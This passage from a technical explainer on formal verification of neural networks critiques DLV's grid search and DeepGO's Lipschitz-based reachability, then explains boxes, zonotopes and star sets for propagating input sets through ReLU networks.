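When the search begins in a hidden layer, though, the user may not have specified η₀. In that case the paper requires only that some image, at any distance from the original, produce the hidden point and receive a different class.

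### Nine points that miss a class change

The paper's smallest experiment shows the weakness of a coarse grid and the intended remedy. Huang and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 points to classify points in the plane as above or below a curve. The network has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each, and two outputs. Its accuracy is above 99 per cent.

They then asked DLV about the input (3.59, 1.11), with a span of 1 in each direction. The region is the square

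η₀ = [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11],

and the grid has nine points: the centre, the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides. All nine have the same class, so N, η₀, Δ₀ ⊨ x holds and the algorithm reports the network safe in layer 0. But the network does change class inside the square, between the grid points, so N, η₀ ⊨ x is false.

Here the eight manipulations are valid, the set of ladders is complete, the boxes fill the square, and the search varies both coordinates. The only formal requirement not met is minimality, and because of that the verdict "safe" is wrong.

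DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, where it selected neurons 17 and 19 of the 20 and let them vary by 3.6 and 3.52 around their original values. When mapped back to the plane, the new grid points fall in different places from the old ones. One lands on the other side of the network's boundary, so the search in layer 1 ended with a counterexample.

Layer-by-layer search succeeds here, but only to a limited extent. Refinement requires the new grid to reproduce the old manipulations, at least approximately, and where its additional points fall depends on the network's weights. Theorem 3 does not ensure that any of them hits a region of the wrong class. If the points in layer 1 and the later layers had also missed that region, DLV would have wrongly returned "safe". In two dimensions, a finer grid in the input square is a simpler way to look more closely, since steps of 0.1 give only 441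 points.

### Testing the premises

A final "safe" result rules out counterexamples in η₀ only if the manipulations are minimal in some layer, the regions include every perturbation of interest, the search within each region is exhaustive, and the refinement between layers is exact. All four conditions are doubtful on real image networks.

Huang and colleagues state that deciding whether a set of manipulations is minimal is generally intractable for a deep network. They respond that refinement makes the steps finer from layer to layer, and that in a discrete setting the steps can't get smaller than one unit. This gives reason to expect fewer misses, but no way to know when the steps are fine enough. The grey levels of pixels don't help much either, because the image experiments start in hidden layers with a user-set span of 1, and a change of 1 in a hidden neuron does not correspond to one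 grey level in a pixel.

**Selected neurons.** In the experiment on handwritten digits, DLV varies at most 150 of the 21,632 neurons in the first layer, or 0.7 per cent. What happens to the rest is unclear, because the paper's formula for the region lists only the selected neurons. If the others keep their original values, as in the paper's definition of a feature, the region leaves out almost every real perturbation, since changing a single pixel usually changes many neurons. If the others may take any value, the region can be large enough, but two images may agree on all 150 selected neurons and still have different classes, and the search tests only one of them. Under either reading, the verdict does not cover an ℓ∞ ball around the image.

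**Independent features.** Even 150 neurons are too many for an exhaustive search, since with three values each they have about 4 × 10⁷¹ combinations. DLV divides them into groups, called features, and assumes it can manipulate the features one at a time and in any order. The image experiments use five neurons per feature, so 150 neurons make 30 features with 243 combinations each, or 7,290 in total.

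The assumption means the search needs much less computation, but it can easily fail. It fails in the running example when t is 1.25, x₁ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. Starting from (0, 0), changing either input alone raises y to at most 1, so both searches find only class A. Changing both inputs to reach (0.5, 1) gives y = 1.5, which is class B.

DLV tries some combinations. It can follow a single path, manipulating the features in order of prominence, or explore many orders with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples paths and gradually favours the promising ones. In some cases, the tree search finds counterexamples closer to the original image. However, it is guaranteed to converge only with infinite sampling, and a run that stops after some minutes has not exhausted the tree.

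**Exact refinement.** Theorem 3 requires the sequence in layer k to end exactly at the right point. With the approximation, that point lies somewhere inside a box, and DLV tests the corners. If the class inside the box differs from the class at both corners, the search misses it, so the approximate version again depends on something like minimality. The precision was 0.1 in the two-dimensional experiment and 1.0, as large as the span, in all the image experiments.

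The paper assumes that every point in the region deserves the same label, and it also extends this assumption to hidden layers. A person can't judge which label a list of 21,632 neuron values deserves, so in practice the only check is to look at the image that DLV maps back.

### The image experiments

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on four image networks, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the settings and the time to find a counterexample.

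| Images | Starting layer | Most neurons varied | Time to find a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 | 150 of 21,632 | Up to several minutes |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 500 | Seconds to 20 minutes |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1 | 1,000 | Seconds to about 20 minutes |
| Large colour photographs (ImageNet, VGG16 network) | 2 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | Not reported |

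The MNIST network has 600,810 parameters and an accuracy above 99 per cent. For most digits, DLV found a class change after altering fewer than 100 neurons in the first layer, and for some it needed fewer than 30. When Huang and colleagues limited the search to 40 neurons, DLV was able to search every layer for some images and report them safe throughout.

This is the most complete positive verdict in the paper, but it is still narrow. DLV found no class change when it moved up to 40 selected neurons by steps of 1, or when it examined the corresponding manipulations in later layers. Those 40 neurons have about 10¹⁹ combinations, so the verdict also depends on the features being independent. Because the search starts in layer 1, the verdict has no radius in pixels, so it does not support a claim such as "robust at ℓ∞ radius 0.1".

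For a CIFAR-10 network with 1,250,858 parameters, the verdict depended on how many neurons DLV could change. Huang and colleagues raised this limit from 25 to 145 in steps of 20, and the verdict was "safe" for every image in the series except the last, which the network classified as a truck. The earlier "safe" verdicts apply only to the smaller regions. With the limit at 500, DLV found counterexamples for a range of photographs, but the alterations were visible to a person.

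On traffic signs, Huang and colleagues used the search over many paths and reported only counterexamples, with no "safe" verdicts. After about 20 minutes, the search found an altered stop sign that the network classified as a speed limit of 30, with confidence 0.79. Within seconds, it found an altered speed limit of 80 that the network classified as 30, with confidence 0.99. The network also classified an altered "go right" sign as "go straight".

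The paper gives distances for two of these images. For the stop sign, the ℓ1 distance is 0.045 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.19. By the usual definitions, an ℓ1 distance is never smaller than the ℓ2 distance, so Huang and colleagues must have rescaled the figures, perhaps by averaging over pixels. These distances are not comparable with the radii in other verification results.

VGG16, with 138,357,544 parameters, was by far the largest network. DLV started in its second layer. For one photograph of a street sign, it found a counterexample by changing 6,346 neurons, 0.2 per cent of the layer, after which the network classified the sign as a bird house. It reported another street sign safe for changes to 20,000 neurons. The photo caption's more cautious wording, that the tool "cannot find an adversarial example" for the second sign, is better because three values for each of 20,000 neurons give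 about 10⁹⁵⁴² combinations, while 4,000 independent features of five neurons each give fewer than a million.

The size of VGG16 is weak evidence that DLV scales, because the parameter count mainly determines how long it takes to run the network on one input. How much DLV verifies depends on how many neurons it varies and how finely, and the computation this requires grows exponentially. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that verification is exponential in the number of features, with "prohibitive complexity for larger images". The result sounded impressive at the time because Reluplex, which encodes the whole network as constraints, had handled 300 ReLU neurons. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, cites the experiments with more than a hundred million parameters as evidence that the algorithm scales.

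The counterexamples, by contrast, do not depend on any of the four premises, and DLV found them within minutes on an ordinary laptop. DLV clearly worked as an attack, and Huang and colleagues also compared it with the attack methods FGSM and JSMA.

### Is DLV sound?

The literature disagrees about how to label the method, partly because some papers swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". Huang and colleagues describe their propagation through the layers as sound, and as complete if the manipulations are minimal. By "complete" they mean that the search finds every misclassification that exists, which most of the literature calls soundness. Liu and colleagues follow the more common usage and class the original DLV as always complete, but sound only if the manipulations are minimal. The version in their own teaching code is sound but not complete, so results obtained with it don't carry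 over to the original.

The certification survey omits the condition. It calls the method sound and complete, and concludes that if the algorithm finds no adversarial example, then none exists for the region and manipulations considered. If this claim covers every point in the region, the nine-point grid is a counterexample. The claim is true only of the points that the manipulations reach, and a certification authority would also want to know about the rest of the region.

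In their later survey, Huang, Kroening and colleagues repeat that the framework guarantees finding a misclassification if there is one, but add that subsequent work ensured minimality by using a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues that if a network has such a constant, it is enough to test the images on a grid with a small enough step. One keeps reducing the step until either a grid image is misclassified or every grid image can stand for all the images within half a step of it. The assumption that no misclassification lies between the points can then be checked by calculation, provided that one knows the constant and has the computing power to test the number of points it requires.

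## Output ranges from Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant can bound a network's output directly, as well as show that a grid of test points is fine enough. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents DeepGO, a tool that evaluates the network at a few chosen points and uses the constant to bound the output everywhere else.

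### One problem in place of several

Let o be a function that maps the network's outputs to a single number, and let w(x) = o(f(x)). Given a box X of inputs, DeepGO estimates the minimum and maximum of w on X, each to within a tolerance τ. Because w is continuous and X is connected, the reachable set of w is the whole interval from its minimum to its maximum.

Different choices of o give different verification problems:

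- **Output range.** If o picks out the score of one class, the result is the range of that score over the box.
- **Safety.** Let o be the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Theorem 2 of the paper states that the network is safe on X exactly when the greatest value of o is at most zero. The decision has an error of up to 2τ, so a result very close to zero settles nothing.
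- **Robustness comparison.** The difference between the greatest and least values is the reachability diameter. Of two networks on the same box, the paper calls the one with the smaller diameter more robust, and it compares two boxes for one network in the same way.

The diameter of the output range measures a network's sensitivity, not its safety, which depends on whether the predicted class stays the same. With two classes, a network whose confidence in the original class ranges from 45 to 55 per cent has a diameter of only 0.1, but its predicted class changes for some perturbations, while a network whose confidence ranges from 60 to 100 per cent has a diameter of 0.4 and always predicts the original class.

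The formal definition also allows intervals that are much too narrow, because it requires only that the reported interval extend no more than τ beyond the true range. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) instead requires each end to lie within τ of the true value. The interval can still fall short by τ, so a safety proof has to include a margin of that size.

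In one of Ruan and colleagues' experiments, eight pixels of a 14 × 14 digit image could take any value from black to white while the rest stayed fixed. For a picture of a 0, DeepGO computed a range of 74.36 to 99.98 per cent for the network's confidence in "0". Confidences sum to 100 per cent, so no other class could exceed 25.64 per cent, and the network classifies every allowed image as a 0 even after allowing for the tolerance of 5 percentage points. For a picture of a 9, a 19-layer network's confidence in "9" ranged from 1.8 to 100 per cent, and the image at the lower end was a counterexample that the network classified as an 8.

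### The sawtooth

A number K is a Lipschitz constant of w if, for any two inputs x and x′ in the box,

|w(x) − w(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them in a stated norm. Any larger number is then also a Lipschitz constant, and the smallest is the best one.

Take a single input first. If DeepGO has evaluated w at a point p, then w(x) can be no lower than w(p) − K|x − p|. The graph of this bound is a pair of lines that slope down from the known value on both sides. With several evaluated points, the highest of these lines at each x is still a lower bound on w, and together they look like the teeth of a saw. Between neighbouring points a and b, the lines meet at

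x = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K),

at a height of

z = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

To find the minimum of w, DeepGO repeats four steps:

1. Find the lowest tip. Its height is a lower bound on the minimum.
2. Evaluate w at that tip's position, which replaces one tooth with two shallower ones.
3. Record the smallest value of w seen so far, which is an upper bound on the minimum.
4. Stop if the two bounds differ by no more than τ.

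For example, let w(x) = −2·ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. This is −y along the line x₂ = 0 of the running example, so its minimum gives the greatest y on that line. The slope is at most 2 in magnitude, so K = 2.5 is a valid constant. The end points give w(−1) = 0 and w(1) = −2, so the upper bound on the minimum is −2, and the tip between them has height −1 − 2.5 = −3.5. The tip is at x = 0.4, where w = −0.8. The two new tips both have height −2.15, so after three evaluations, the minimum is known to lie between −2.15 and −2. Two more evaluations, at x = −0.14 and x = 0.94, raise the lower bound to −2.015.

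Each evaluation raises the tip by half the distance between the tip and the value of w at that point. That distance is more than τ until the search stops, so each step raises the tip by more than τ/2. A larger K makes the teeth deeper and the search longer. With K = 10, the first lower bound in this example would have been −11.

### Why the number of inputs matters most

For several inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another. To maximise y over the square in the running example, an outer search chooses values of x₁, and for each one an inner search over x₂ finds the greatest y. At x₁ = 0.4 the inner search finds 1.4, and at x₁ = 1 it finds 2. The outer search maximises these results as a function of x₁.

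Nesting the searches multiplies the numbers of evaluations, although the errors only add up. If each search takes ten evaluations, two pixels take 100, eight take 100 million, and all 784 pixels of a digit take 10⁷⁸⁴. DeepGO can save some work by comparing all the open subproblems and continuing with the most promising. But Zhang and colleagues, using a tool with the same nesting, found that the running time grew exponentially with the number of perturbed pixels.

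Network size matters much less. DeepGO runs the network without encoding its neurons as constraints, so a larger network mainly makes each evaluation slower, although it may also have a larger Lipschitz constant. Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, a verifier that alternates local search with mixed-integer linear programming. Each tool had to find, to within 0.01, the output range of networks with two inputs, each between 0 and 10.

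| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | Timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | Timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 57.8 s | Timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48.4 s | Timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO averaged about 5 seconds, 36 times faster than SHERLOCK. However, Ruan and colleagues copied the other tools' times from the SHERLOCK paper and trained their own networks on its data, so the tools did not all run on the same weights. The hardware favoured the older tools, which ran on a 23-core workstation while DeepGO ran on a laptop. The table supports the claim that DeepGO scales well with the number of neurons, but the networks had only two inputs, which is close to the best case for a nested search, so the results don't show how it scales with more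 inputs.

Ruan and colleagues count it as an advantage that the running time depends on the number of inputs rather than neurons, because networks usually have far more neurons than inputs. This is true of ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and 300 neurons. But in an ℓ∞ ball around a photograph, every pixel may change, and a running time exponential in the number of inputs is prohibitive.

### Where the constant comes from

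The lower bounds are guaranteed only if K is a valid Lipschitz constant, and they depend heavily on its value. In the running example, y is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. If neither input changes by more than d, none of these terms changes by more than 2d, so 2 is a Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. At the centre of the square y is 0, and every other point is within distance 1, so y is at most 2 on the square. This single evaluation gives the exact maximum, which proves class A at t = 2.5.

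The easy way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a real network is to multiply the constants of its layers. In the running example, each of the sums z₁ and z₂ can change by 2d, the ReLUs don't increase that change, and the last layer adds two numbers, which doubles it. The product is 4, so the bound is y ≤ 4, which is too loose to verify the property even at t = 3.5. The product allows for z₁ and z₂ both rising by 2, but z₁ can rise by 2 only if x₂ increases, and z₂ only if x₂ decreases. Each further layer can loosen the bound in the same way. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the product as typically far too pessimistic for ordinary networks, but computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

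DeepGO therefore estimates the Lipschitz constant as it runs, by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points by a factor η greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this does not compromise convergence, because in the limit the steepest slope approaches the true maximum and η raises the estimate above it. But the search stops after finitely many evaluations, when the estimate may still be too small.

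The running example shows how this can fail. With x₁ fixed at 0, y equals |x₂|. To find the minimum of y for x₂ between −1 and 1, the search evaluates the two end points and gets 1 at both. The slope between them is 0, so the estimate of K is 0 whatever η is. The sawtooth is then flat at height 1, the two bounds agree, and the search stops with a minimum of 1, although the true minimum is 0, at x₂ = 0. An extra starting point would avoid this failure, but the search could still miss a narrow enough dip between the evaluated points.

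The limit argument also requires the evaluated points to eventually fill the whole interval. An estimate that is too low can prevent this by closing the gap between the bounds too early.

If K is valid, both bounds hold no matter when the search stops. With the running estimate, only the smallest value seen is certain, because the network produces it at a known input. Counterexamples are therefore reliable, but a "safe" verdict assumes, without checking, that the estimate is a valid K. Zhang and colleagues saw this in practice when they set K by hand. Their tool gave a false safe radius with K = 0.1. They report that it found the exact radius with K = 1 or more, and that larger values only increased the number of iterations.

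Bounding the Lipschitz constant before the search begins can preserve the guarantee. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) computes this bound with a convex program, an optimisation problem that solvers can handle reliably. It then divides the input region into smaller pieces until the output bounds are tight enough.

### Black-box successors

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' DeepAgn needs only the network's confidence scores, not its weights. They used it on recurrent networks, which process a sequence item by item, and on a hybrid network that reads scanned text. DeepAgn finds the largest safe radius by repeating the range computation for different radii. For a network that classifies one-second recordings, that radius was 0.1591 when seven of the 8,000 input values were allowed to change.

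On one recurrent network for handwritten digits, DeepAgn's average safe radius was 0.5227, against 0.0198 for POPQORN, a tool that derives its bounds from the weights. DeepAgn's figure is plausible because it is below 0.8427, the average distance at which an attack found counterexamples. It is 26 times POPQORN's, but the two are not directly comparable because POPQORN's radius is a proven lower bound, while DeepAgn's relies on the same running estimate of the Lipschitz constant that DeepGO uses. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) extends the approach to systems controlled by networks, again with constants estimated from sampled slopes.

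A black-box tool needs to get its Lipschitz constant from a source other than queries, because two networks can give the same outputs at any finite number of queried inputs and still differ at inputs in between.

### Networks with a built-in constant

If a good constant is hard to find for a trained network, one can instead fix the constant before training, for example by using layers that stretch every direction equally. The first layer of the running example does this in the ℓ2 norm, so the product of the two layers' constants, √2 · √2 = 2, is the network's true constant. Orthogonal layers also stretch every direction equally, by a factor of exactly 1, since they preserve the length of every vector.

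Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use such layers in a network called BRONet. Training adjusts a matrix V freely, and the layer applies

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which is orthogonal for every V with linearly independent columns. It reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of those columns and keeps the rest. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W sends (a, b) to (−b, −a). For convolutions, BRONet applies the same formula to each frequency of a Fourier transform. Some rival constructions only approximate an orthogonal matrix, and Lai and colleagues warn that the approximation error can break the bound on which the certificate relies.

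With a known ℓ2 constant K for the whole vector of scores, one run of the network gives a certified radius:

ε = margin / (√2 · K).

A perturbation of length ε moves the score vector by at most Kε and changes the difference between two scores by at most √2Kε. Brau and colleagues give the general version, in which √2 becomes 2 for the ℓ∞ norm. At the centre of the running example with t = 2.5, the formula gives 2.5/(2√2), about 0.88, although the nearest class change is at distance 1.25. The formula gives a smaller distance because it allows both scores to move, while the score of class A is constant. BRONet uses a related bound that suits its normalised last layer.

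Lai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on a medium-sized BRONet. Each cell below lists the certified accuracy and then the accuracy under attack, in per cent. At radius 0 the two are the same.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.1 | 54.3 | 41.0 |
| 36/255 | 69.9 / 76.1 | 40.0 / 47.3 | 29.2 / 36.3 |
| 72/255 | 55.3 / 69.7 | 28.7 / 41.0 | 19.7 / 31.7 |
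| 108/255 | 40.4 / 62.6 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 12.3 / 27.5 |

The true share of correct and robust images lies between the two numbers. On CIFAR-10, the gap between them widens from 6 points to 22 as the radius grows. These radii are small. Raising all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 55/255, which is outside the smallest ball.

The fixed constant also limits what the network can learn. *LiST* (2026) argues that holding it at 1 often prevents a network from producing the large margins that certification needs. Making the network larger helps somewhat. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a network of this type with 512 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and synthetic images. It classified 92.7 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, against 87.2 per cent for a 68-million-parameter BRONet also trained with synthetic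 data. However, its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 was only 55.8 per cent, against 54.5 per cent for BRONet.

Ruan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that all known layers used in classification were Lipschitz continuous. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has since become common in classifiers, and standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. It does have one on a bounded box, but that constant can be very large. Some replacements for standard attention have a controlled constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

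## Propagating sets forward: boxes, zonotopes and star sets

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives y ≤ 4 in the running example, twice the true maximum. The product reduces each layer to one number and drops the information about which input caused which change. Set propagation keeps some of that information by passing a geometric shape through the network one layer at a time. Each kind of shape needs one rule for the affine map and another for the activation. Most tools use boxes, zonotopes or star sets, which lose precision at different steps.

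### Boxes

A box gives each neuron an interval and nothing else. If c holds the midpoints of the intervals and r their half-widths, the affine map z = Wa + b produces a box with

c′ = Wc + b, r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. This rule is exact for a single neuron, stable or unstable. Researchers call the whole procedure interval bound propagation.

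In the running example, the input square has midpoints 0 and half-widths 1, and every weight has absolute value 1, so z₁ and z₂ both get the interval [−2, 2]. The ReLUs map each interval to [0, 2], and adding these gives y the range [0, 4].

The error comes from the affine map. The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are each exact, but the box allows every combination of their values. It contains the corner (2, 2), which would require x₁ = 2. The true set is a diamond with half the area of the box. When the last layer adds the two neurons, the bound calculation adds their maxima, even though no single input attains both.

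Depth makes this worse, even without activations. Applying the running example's matrix twice doubles every vector, so two such layers send the input square to a square of half-width 2, but the box after two layers has half-width 4. After 20 layers, the box is 1,024 times too wide in each direction. Boxes give useful bounds mainly for shallow networks, tiny input regions, and networks trained to keep the intervals small.

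Boxes need very little computation, though. A box stores two numbers per neuron, and propagating it takes about as long as running the network twice. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, a VNN-COMP 2026 entrant, combined boxes with repeated splitting of the input region.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes every neuron as an affine function of the same list of variables:

Z = {c + Gβ : every βⱼ lies between −1 and 1}.

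The vector c is the centre, and the columns of the matrix G are the generators. If the rows of G for two neurons both use β₁, the neurons' values change together when β₁ changes. A box cannot express this dependence because it is a zonotope in which every neuron has its own variable. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies zonotopes to properties that relate two runs of a network.

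The affine map gives c′ = Wc + b and G′ = WG, and this step is exact. In the running example, x₁ = β₁ and x₂ = β₂, so the first layer gives z₁ = β₁ + β₂ and z₂ = β₁ − β₂, which describes the diamond exactly.

To find the interval [l, u] of a neuron, the verifier adds up the absolute values in its row of G and takes that distance on either side of the centre. If l is at least 0, ReLU changes nothing. If u is at most 0, the neuron's output is 0. Only an unstable neuron causes an error, because no affine function matches ReLU on both sides of zero. The verifier replaces ReLU by a line of slope λ and bounds the difference. For a slope between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) − λz equals 0 at z = 0, −λl at the lower end and (1 − λ)u at the upper end, so it lies between 0 and the larger of the last two values. That larger value is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

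λ = u/(u − l), μ = −lu/(2(u − l)),

and the neuron's output becomes λz + μ + μβₙₑw, with a new variable βₙₑw between −1 and 1. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses this slope and offset. Plotted against z, the enclosure is a parallelogram around the graph of ReLU.

Both neurons in the running example have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both ½:

ReLU(z₁) → ½(β₁ + β₂) + ½ + ½β₃
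ReLU(z₂) → ½(β₁ − β₂) + ½ + ½β₄
y → 1 + β₁ + ½β₃ + ½β₄.

The two β₂ terms cancel in the sum, so the range of y is 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3]. At t = 3.5, this proves class A for the whole square. The box cannot prove it because its upper bound is 4.

The zonotope's lower bound, however, is worse than the box's. A sum of ReLUs cannot be negative, but the parallelogram includes negative outputs where z is negative. At the input (−1, 0), for example, both sums are −1 and each parallelogram allows outputs from −½ to ½. A verifier could prove y > −0.5 with the box but not with the zonotope. Since both ranges contain the true one, the verifier can compute both and keep their intersection, [0, 3]. Intersecting the ranges also helps inside a network. If another ReLU followed y, the zonotope alone would classify that neuron as unstable and add an unnecessary error, whereas the box shows that it is stable.

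The slope λ controls this trade-off. With λ = 0, the neuron's output is a new variable that ranges over [0, u] and has no connection to the input, and y again ranges over [0, 4].

Zonotopes take much more memory than boxes. For a layer of n neurons, a zonotope with p generators needs n(p + 1) numbers, and the affine map takes about p + 1 times as much computation as for one input. Every unstable neuron adds a generator. The digit network of Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues has 21,632 neurons in its first layer. If all 784 pixels can vary and half of those neurons are unstable, the zonotope has 11,600 generators, and the full matrix holds about 250 million numbers, or one gigabyte at four bytes each. The box for the same layer holds 43,264 numbers.

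The usual remedy, described in Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), is to eliminate some generators periodically using a heuristic. For instance, a verifier can replace the shortest generators with a box that encloses their contribution. The result is still sound, but it loses the dependence those generators encoded.

### Star sets

A star set also describes each neuron as an affine function of shared variables, but lets those variables satisfy any system of linear inequalities:

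S = {c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

Unlike a zonotope, a star set need not be symmetric about its centre, so it can describe a triangle, such as the exact reachable set after the ReLUs in the running example. The affine map is exact and changes c and V but not the inequalities.

For an unstable neuron, the verifier adds a variable a for the neuron's output and three inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

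Star sets enclose the graph of ReLU on [l, u] in a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set containing the graph. The triangle's area is |l|u/2, always half that of the zonotope's parallelogram. In the running example, the triangle has area 2, the parallelogram 4, and the box's rectangle 8.

The third inequality limits each ReLU output to at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two limits gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, and the first inequality gives y ≥ 0. The star set's range is therefore [0, 3]. The remaining excess comes from inputs such as (1, 0), where both sums are 1 and each triangle allows an output of 1.5. A verifier can remove it by splitting the star set at z = 0 for each unstable neuron, but this requires computation comparable to that of the exact methods.

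With this tighter shape, the verifier can no longer compute a neuron's bounds as a simple sum. It has to solve two linear programs per neuron, one for the minimum and one for the maximum, and each includes the variables and inequalities from all earlier layers. Constrained zonotopes, which add linear conditions on β to an ordinary zonotope, have the same difficulty. *Out of the Shadows* (2025), from the team that develops the CORA verifier at the Technical University of Munich, notes that these linear programs limit the use of graphics processors, and it computes approximate bounds instead.

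| | Box | Zonotope | Star set with triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | Loses dependence | Exact | Exact |
| Unstable ReLU | Rectangle | Parallelogram | Triangle |
| Numbers for n neurons | 2n | n(p + 1) | n(p + 1), plus the inequalities |
| Bounds of one neuron | Already stored | One sum | Two linear programs |
| Range of y (exact: [0, 2]) | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] |
| Class A at t = 3.5 | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
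| Class A at t = 2.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### A second pass

A zonotope links outputs to inputs through shared variables, so a failed proof can still narrow down where a counterexample could be. At t = 2.5, an unsafe output needs 1 + β₁ + ½β₃ + ½β₄ ≥ 2.5. Even with β₃ and β₄ at their maximum of 1, this requires β₁ ≥ 0.5. Since β₁ is x₁, every input with x₁ below 0.5 is safe.

The verifier can then start again with x₁ between 0.5 and 1. Both sums now lie in [−0.5, 2], so λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2, and y is at most 1.6x₁ + 0.8. This bound is largest at x₁ = 1, where it equals 2.4. Because 2.4 is below 2.5, this proves that the network outputs class A on the whole square.

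CORA repeats this refinement as it splits the problem into subproblems. *Out of the Shadows* reports that on ACAS Xu, refinement cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 and the longest running time from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. The average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, because each round takes more work. CORA solved 185 problems, or 99.5 per cent, with or without refinement, so on this benchmark refinement mainly helps with the slowest cases.

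### From input cells to ImageStars

The early output-range estimates of Xiang, Tran and Johnson divided the input set into small cells, ran the network on the centre of each, and bounded how much the output could vary within the cell, rather than carrying one shape through the network. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of evaluations in DeepGO. Xiang, Tran and Johnson's exact method for ReLU networks needs no cells, but it can produce a new polyhedron for every combination of signs of the ReLU inputs.

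Zonotopes offered a single shape of manageable size. Albarghouthi credits Girard with introducing them in 2005 for checking systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and Gehr and colleagues with first using them on neural networks in 2018. Their verifier, AI2, is built on abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this technique as replacing each operation of the network with an operation on shapes whose output is guaranteed to contain all true results.

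AI2 treats ReLU like an if-statement in a program. It cuts the shape at z = 0, processes the two parts separately and encloses the results in one shape. This is imprecise with zonotopes because the pieces and their union are usually not zonotopes. Later in 2018, Singh and colleagues replaced the cutting and joining in DeepZ with the single formula for λ and μ.

Star sets, which Tran, Johnson and colleagues applied to networks from 2019, recovered the precision of polyhedra in a form that is easier to compute with. If a polyhedron is stored only as a list of inequalities, computing its image under an affine map can be slow, especially when the map reduces the number of dimensions. With a star set, the program only multiplies matrices. ImageStars, from 2020, adapt this to convolutional networks by storing the centre and every column of V as an image with height, width and colour channels. A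 convolution can then be applied directly to each of these images, without being written out as an enormous matrix. The competition tool nnenum uses ImageStars for all the linear layers that the standard ONNX software supports.

Recent work on speeding up the analysis has mostly reimplemented the established shapes. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, which runs eight analyses, including interval propagation and DeepZ, on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. The 44 test networks range from small fully connected ones to residual networks with millions of neurons. ERAN, an older tool that also implements DeepZ, runs only on CPUs. Faster code computes the bounds sooner but doesn't tighten them, because the formula for an unstable neuron stays the same.

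### Sigmoids and max-pooling

Zonotopes can enclose any activation that lies close to a line. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how CORA picks a linear approximation of the activation over the neuron's interval and adds an interval that bounds the error.

For the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a safe choice of λ is the smaller of the slopes at l and u. The sigmoid's slope is at least λ everywhere between l and u, so σ(z) − λz never decreases there, and its values at l and u bound the error. On [−2, 2], λ is 0.105 and σ(z) stays within 0.171 of 0.105z + 0.5. A box would only give 0.5 ± 0.381. Because the sigmoid has no straight piece, every sigmoid neuron whose input varies adds an error, whereas a stable ReLU adds none.

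Max-pooling reduces to ReLU through the identity

max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p),

which a verifier can apply repeatedly to larger blocks. Shared variables help here too. If p = β₁ + 0.5 and q = β₁, the intervals [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1, 1] overlap, so a box cannot tell which is larger. The zonotope gives q − p = −0.5 for every input, and the maximum is exactly p. When the difference can have either sign, a star-set method can split into cases. It can also add a variable that is at least as large as every entry in the block and no larger than their highest upper bound.

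### Attention

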